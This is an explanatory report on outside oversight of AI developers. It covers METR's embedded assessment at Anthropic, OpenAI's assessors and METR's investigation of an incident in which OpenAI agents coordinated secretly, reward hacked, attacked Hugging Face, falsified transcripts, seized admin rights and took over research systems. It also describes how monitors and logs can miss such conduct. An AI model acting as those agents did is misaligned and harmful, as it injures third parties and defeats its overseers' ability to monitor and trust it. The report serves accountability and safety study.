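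Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR passes in the sense that it takes no payment and would survive if Anthropic ended the arrangement. But its work inside Anthropic would stop as soon as the company switched off the laptops, which is a fairly clear form of operational dependence.

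The analysis also depends on Anthropic. Anthropic supplied free tokens for METR's assessment that autumn, and METR used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The tokens were for Claude, so METR was presumably using Claude to study data about Anthropic's own models, which leaves the analysis with little substrate independence. METR could repeat the most important steps with a rival's model, but Anthropic would probably not want its secrets on a rival's servers. An open-weight model running on a computer inside Anthropic would avoid both problems.

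### The November 2026 assessment

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use inside the company.

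Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

Readers can examine part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

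The wider public heard little about that uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but only someone with the private version could have seen how close the estimate was to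 two.

METR reviewed the same report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and according to Brinsa it didn't ask to. It relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them, so its main calculation would be wrong if those scores were wrong. Rerunning even a few of the benchmarks would have helped METR check them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

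### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, not just the narrow categories in the October terms. This may be because the work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced those terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported the company's reasons without endorsing them, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

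METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can check how much of the support for each conclusion is hidden. For the claim that progress has doubled, they can see the index scores and the objections to them. Those scores alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's choice of about two rests partly on material that readers can't see. There is more reason for caution about the 80 percent figure, because METR's staff called it a guess and some of the evidence for weighing other explanations is redacted. If METR had simply deleted the hidden evidence, all its conclusions might have looked equally well supported.

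The table can describe the missing evidence only in general terms because METR found some redactions hard to explain without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. A second evaluator with the same access could test this without Anthropic publishing more of the evidence.

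### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access on September 12, shortly after Amodei's commitment. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for assessors. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense when an assessor finds that a company broke its own rules, because nobody can exploit that finding.

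On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate job.

Apollo Research has the most detailed public plan. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims they will assess:

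- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring such behaviour out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use will be especially hard to confirm because that requires complete records of what OpenAI's agents have done. One transcript of an attempt would disprove it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, checkpoints and training data, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If the monitors missed an attempt, the flagged behaviour won't include it.

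METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can choose what to prioritise within that run and sample checkpoints and records from it. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, examining how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

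Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do a lot for safety by helping OpenAI find faults in its models, but the public will learn mostly what the two companies choose to share.

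### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If they don't, it can ask OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

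The rule protects OpenAI from having a confused remark published as fact, but it also gives the company an easy way to keep out an unwelcome one. Being able to report a refusal helps, though readers learn less from each refusal if OpenAI refuses often. A single refusal among 20 statements would make readers want to know why, but they would learn almost nothing if OpenAI's lawyers routinely declined all 20.

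| | Anthropic's October terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records for four agreed claims |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Apollo needs attestation or independent proof before publishing |
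| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

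OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Altman said an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable." Apollo Research calls the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, so it doesn't claim full access either. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

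The critics are right that selected access for a fixed list of questions is much less than an employee has. But with a fixed list, the company can't easily change the question after seeing the answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, recommended building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. It also warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

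### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's position with that of the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Both work on site for long periods, read confidential records and get to know the staff. But bank examiners have a legal right to that access. Under the US statute that Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent, a federal official appoints national bank examiners, who can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't replace or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

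METR can publish what it finds, a right that bank examiners generally lack. Examiners' reports are usually confidential, but if they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it. METR can only tell Anthropic and the public. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner, because publicity is METR's main source of influence.

Overseers with a legal right of access can still censor themselves. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings she had secretly made while examining Goldman Sachs. On them, some of her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. Goldman could not shut the examiners out, so any reluctance must have had another cause, perhaps the habit of getting along with people they saw every day. METR's staff face the same social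 pressure and could also lose access.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint experts, who are closer to bank examiners because the company doesn't choose them.

### METR's ties and Apollo's fees

SE Gyges objects to the bank comparison and to METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same standard. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment supports the point about size, since two and a half people spent eleven weeks mainly on one question.

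Gyges also traces some of METR's money back towards Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient funded, and received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient also funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

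These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding to benefit Anthropic. METR has publicly criticised the company several times. It rejected the evidence in the February report and told readers in November how much Anthropic had removed. This counts against the idea that METR merely gives Anthropic the appearance of oversight, though it doesn't rule out self-censorship. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That would cost little compared with the value of the access, and would give readers better evidence than METR's own assurances.

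Apollo Research funds its work differently, generally asking the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo doesn't have to rely on donors with stakes in AI companies, but it may hesitate to upset a paying customer, while METR has the opposite problem.

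### Proposed safeguards

Some safeguards would work under either method of payment. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR or Apollo Research, want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's protocols include sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own terms, and an evaluator that insists on better ones risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor.

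More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding to continue even when the findings are unflattering. These protections would reduce self-censorship more than relying on evaluators to be brave.

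The signatories also think evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as another evaluator seems hard to reconcile with this, since the two companies formed a joint business group in 2025 to help large organisations adopt Claude.

Under the letter's conditions, companies could redact information only through a time-limited process and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. If this also meant that redactions expired, it would suit the November assessment well, because a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years. Publishing the evidence then would let outsiders check METR's judgement.

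Some people could read the hidden evidence much sooner. Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing full, unredacted reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Charnock and colleagues also propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could read METR's unredacted assessments without helping any competitor.

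## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

More than three months before OpenAI named its four assessors, it let a small outside team into its offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The team saw records that outsiders rarely see, but OpenAI provided nearly everything the team used.

### What the agents did

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat. Within hours they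 had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for not getting the text in the intended way, so they tried to fool the grader.

About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, mainly hoping to learn how the grading worked. An unreleased research model ran about 95 percent of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran most or all of the rest. The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, a day after agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

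### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three people investigate. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

The agreement covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions. The team could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed. METR answered that it had, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to break into as intended, which drives agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it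 also shifts some blame from OpenAI's models to the people who built the test. The investigation left for later three questions that METR had wanted to ask after incidents like this: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

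The analysis ran on OpenAI's models, using the roughly $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would have taken almost three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The team eventually ran 12 searches through the full set, which would have taken about 32 hours at the first limit. The models' filters against hacking also interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off.

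Nobody on the team could use the research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out experiments like those the UK institute did with Mythos 5 after its own incident.

### How the investigators tested the records

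OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts. When they asked for more, it added about 200, along with the full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. METR wrote in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions, because it didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing.

On the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the activity the selected transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI looked more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts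 covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

The method worked because the agents had written the message board themselves, so it gave the investigators a separate indication of which transcripts should exist.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI had found them with a simple search for the message board's name, much like the search METR had proposed. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and they believed their transcripts included the agents that wrote six more. With one message in 100 unaccounted for, the true share could be as high as about 5 percent, so a few thousand messages could still have come from agents the team never saw. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, partly because an agent's computer sometimes reset and erased its recent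 history. METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

The larger set changed what the team found. Until the third visit, the investigators could not follow the agents' large joint projects from beginning to end and did not know that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

The team also checked entries that OpenAI had left out of their copy of that part of the software store. The full copy had about 20 million entries, and the team's copy had only the 1.2 million that began with the two letters the agents used to start their messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine the other 18.8 million, which did not look like messages, though most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks. That judgement relied partly on a sample chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol.

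The transcripts did not show when each action happened, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct this in the period available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI provided exact times for 20 actions as a further check.

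Apart from the times the agents had looked up, these tests compared some of OpenAI's records with others. To hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to remove the agent's transcript, its messages and other agents' replies, all consistently and within a few weeks. This would have been difficult, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried. The tests were therefore good at finding accidental gaps and fairly good at discouraging deliberate ones, but they could not prove that the records were genuine.

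### Falsified transcripts

The agents were a bigger threat to the records than the company was. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, included commands or results that an agent had falsified. One transcript shows a command that had never run. It would have printed "REAL," but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST."

All the falsification METR found was small in scale and easy to spot. The agents were testing the trick so that they could later stage a solution that looked honest. Their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to fool the automated grader, rather than people. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader and never checked how an agent had obtained the hidden text.

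METR couldn't rule out subtler cases, since a good falsification would be hard to see. It thought there were few, for two reasons. An agent had to take some steps to set up a falsification, and those steps appeared in its transcript. METR also expected that if some agents had erased all traces of their tampering, others would have erased only some, and it found no such cases. The second argument is weaker if the agents improved quickly. On July 9 they could only add false text in front of a real result, but two days later they could replace the command itself.

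The 7 percent figure is probably too low. The search that produced it missed some tampering the investigators already knew about, including tampering by the agent that started the message board. An earlier search for deception found none of the falsified commands.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By then they had gained administrator rights over the software store that held the board, which let them edit or delete entries. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It could think of little reason for them to want to delete messages, and it considered serious alteration unlikely. But it had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made the copy, when agents had the most power to change the board.

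The agents also exchanged messages outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the software store during the period, but METR did not check this figure carefully. In its own report, OpenAI mentions disabling 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Some of these repositories may date from after July 13, so their number doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate, but an investigator would want to know what they contained.

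### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read themselves. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked as much as they could by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It wrote 122 of the transcripts in the final set, and a research model from the same company wrote most of the others. As an investigator, GPT-5.6 Sol might share the attackers' way of seeing things and so fail to recognise misconduct, or it might deliberately cover for them.

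METR found an example of the first. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The Sol agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change, though those agents had no authority to approve it.

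Sol agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

If Sol was too lenient toward the attackers, that would affect some findings more than others. METR reported that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. This result, one of the more reassuring in the report, came mainly from Sol's searches, though OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression. Leniency is much less likely to have distorted the finding that hundreds of agents knowingly joined an attack, because Sol had no apparent reason to exaggerate it and the investigators read many of the agents' messages themselves.

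*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the episode as a test of the idea that people will have plenty of AI on their side if another AI goes rogue, and concludes that the idea fell short. That seems too strong. METR says an investigation this fast would have been completely infeasible without AI, and the investigation produced a detailed account of a very complicated event. It fell short in using only one company's models when one of them was a suspect.

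### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report covers events before and after the attack, while METR's focuses on how the agents worked together.

According to OpenAI, the first notes between agents date from May. An agent in training needed a file it could not reach, and left a message in the software store asking any agent that found the file to upload it. By late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

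Agents kept using the store so heavily that it failed on July 4. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weakness and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents had a new message board running by the end of July 8. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how important the messages were. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

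These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass OpenAI. METR might never have learned of the June 27 alert, which fell within the agreed dates but outside the seven questions. Those questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and in METR's chronology the security investigation starts on July 5. But OpenAI chose what to admit, so readers can't tell whether there were other alerts. METR neither saw the report before publication nor had permission to confirm its contents.

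*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. The lack of employees' reasoning makes it especially hard to understand the response to the June 27 alert. Perhaps the on-call staff had no authority to stop an expensive test, or they had seen so many agents misbehave that one more case looked normal. OpenAI would need to fix different things depending on which explanation is right.

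The report also draws on outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings. OpenAI hired them to help its lawyers, so the public may never see their work.

METR saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store. OpenAI said the switch had erased the earlier messages, but it also reports that it preserved the old store's storage on July 5. If the messages are still there, a later investigator could study the first message board. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while that board existed, so the board may help explain why the model's agents were so quick to build another.

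### Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face had the only major set of records that did not come from OpenAI. It had detected the intrusion itself and had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. It didn't yet know whose model was responsible, so it had no reason to shape its account to suit OpenAI.

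Hugging Face also used AI to read its log. It first tried commercial models through their APIs, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. METR's team had a similar problem and needed OpenAI to solve it. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company and meant that no OpenAI model was used in the analysis. Hugging Face's investigation was therefore independent of OpenAI in its staff, tools and evidence.

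Hugging Face was investigating a failure of its own security, so it was not neutral. It also runs a platform for open-weight models, so its advice that other companies keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies suits its business, though the advice still seems sound.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence on July 20. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside storage account. OpenAI is the source for this exchange, but inventing it would have been risky because Hugging Face could have contradicted it. The transcripts that METR read also match Hugging Face's statement that the agents lost access on July 13.

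Hugging Face's log could help to test the transcripts. An investigator could pick 100 logged events at random and look for the agent responsible for each, as METR did with the messages. An event with no matching transcript would point to a missing record, and a matching transcript that showed a different command would point to a falsified one. OpenAI would control only one of the two sets of records, and the agents would have had to alter both companies' records to defeat the test. The log can't show what the agents were thinking, how many there were or what they did inside OpenAI.

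### The redactions and the case for refusing

OpenAI let METR describe the broad scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, a much wider right than Anthropic accepted in its October terms. Its redactions included some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those the text mentions.

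Over more than three weeks, OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can see where OpenAI removed something important, but not where METR softened a sentence. METR admits it had its relationships with developers in mind while drafting, which is most worrying where readers can't see the changes. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation, but METR did not see OpenAI's.

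Some critics think an investigation on such terms shouldn't be called independent. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate, and the airline has no right to redact the board's findings. One could also argue that METR should have publicly withdrawn. The agents had begun using message boards in May, during training, a period the team could not examine. By taking part, METR let OpenAI say that outsiders had examined the incident.

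If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which included almost none of the agents' reasoning. The investigation also corrected early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR found that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and that learning how to trick the grader seemed to matter more to them than finding solutions. A developer that expects agents to steal answers will restrict access to the answers, which would have done little to stop these agents.

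OpenAI also gave the team more data when it asked. On August 3, METR asked for much broader data but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting the broader data would have taken too long. It changed its mind after METR submitted a draft in which it warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and on August 12 it invited the team back to see a far more complete set. Being able to measure and describe the gap may have helped METR more than complaining about it would have.

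The extra access was still limited to the agreed dates and questions. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 remained out of scope. That takeover is arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, because an AI that controls its developer's computers could interfere with the tools meant to watch it.

### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had published a proposal for how to investigate AI incidents on July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes it, companies would systematically record incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and would investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies.

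The investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

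| What METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Nearly all relevant transcripts for July 7 to 13, with small gaps, and one from before July 6 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches through training data | None; the causes in training were out of scope |
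| Ablation tests | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, plus drafting elsewhere |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can give the public some basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI was an investigation of that kind. A fuller one would burden the developer more. Ablation tests require retraining at least part of a model, and searching the training data would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets. Running the research model would also be risky, given what it did last time, so the investigators would need a test environment with no route to the internet and someone watching throughout.

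A later team could still run the experiments if OpenAI agreed. OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, and its report does not mention deleting them.

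## Monitoring AI agents with their vendor's logs and models

A company that buys AI agents from a vendor becomes an overseer too. The agents may read contracts, pay invoices or change software, and the company's staff need to know what they did. Staff usually find out from a log that the vendor's software writes and the vendor's computers store. Some companies add a monitor, a program that flags suspicious actions in the log, but the monitor may run on the same vendor's model.

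A paying customer has some advantages over METR at OpenAI. It has a contract, it can switch vendors, and nobody edits its conclusions. But it can only analyse the records the vendor makes and passes on. Microsoft's customers ran into this limit twice between 2023 and 2025.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise files in a company's Microsoft account. When it reads a file for an employee, an entry should appear in the company's audit log. Companies use these entries to investigate leaks, and some need them to comply with privacy law.

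On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot could summarise a file without logging that it had read it, if the answer didn't link to the file. Korman came across the fault while generating log entries to test one of Pistachio's products, so other users had probably triggered it by accident too. A dishonest employee who knew about it could have used Copilot to read files unnoticed.

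Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by July 10, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for August 17. It rated the flaw "important," one step below "critical," but did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track software flaws. At first it explained that customers didn't need to install anything. On August 14, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft informed neither the affected customers nor the public. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier, so some logs may have had gaps for more than a year.

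Microsoft's explanation works for most flaws, because once an automatic update removes a bug, the customer has nothing left to do. But repairing a log doesn't restore the missing entries. A hospital that had used its log in June to rule out a leak needed to know that the log might be incomplete, and only Microsoft could have told every customer.

This was a gap in what the log recorded, so signing the log would not have helped. A customer can look for such gaps by having the agent do something known and checking whether the right entry appears, as Korman did by chance. A company could run this test every day on a few marked files without having to trust the vendor, but it would find gaps only for the kinds of action it tried.

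Repeating the test matters because faults can return. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some administrative actions from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. The actions concerned who could use an agent, how users logged in, whether the agent kept logs and when it went live. Microsoft fixed the logging by October 5, but Datadog later found that two of the four event types it had reported were again missing from the logs some of the time.

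### The email intrusion that only premium customers could see

In 2023, some Microsoft customers lacked log entries because the company charged extra for them. That May and June, a hacking group that US investigators link to China read Microsoft-hosted email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

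The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June 2023, when a rule written by its security staff flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that examined major security failures. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that few, if any, other victims had bought similar logging.

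Victims without the licence had to rely on Microsoft's account of much of what had happened to them. Microsoft turned on the fuller logging once it knew who they were, but it could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. The Commerce Department learned on June 23 that it had been hacked. Microsoft's initial reports dated the theft of the department's data to June 21, but later logs showed that the hackers had first got in on June 6. Some of Microsoft's information came from logs that only its own teams could see. When Commerce asked for those logs, Microsoft shared parts of them, and Commerce could not complete its own assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims didn't have the premium logs either.

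Microsoft also had no logs showing how or when the hackers had stolen the key. In September 2023 it published a post explaining that the key had probably leaked in a snapshot of a crashed program's memory. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence the snapshot contained the key, and in November it told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the post was inaccurate. It didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months, customers judging whether Microsoft's services were safe relied on an explanation they could not check.

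The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs and to show customers a log entry for every access to their data, including access by the cloud company itself. It also wanted the companies to keep these entries for at least six months, and to keep records of access to signing keys until at least two years after a key expires.

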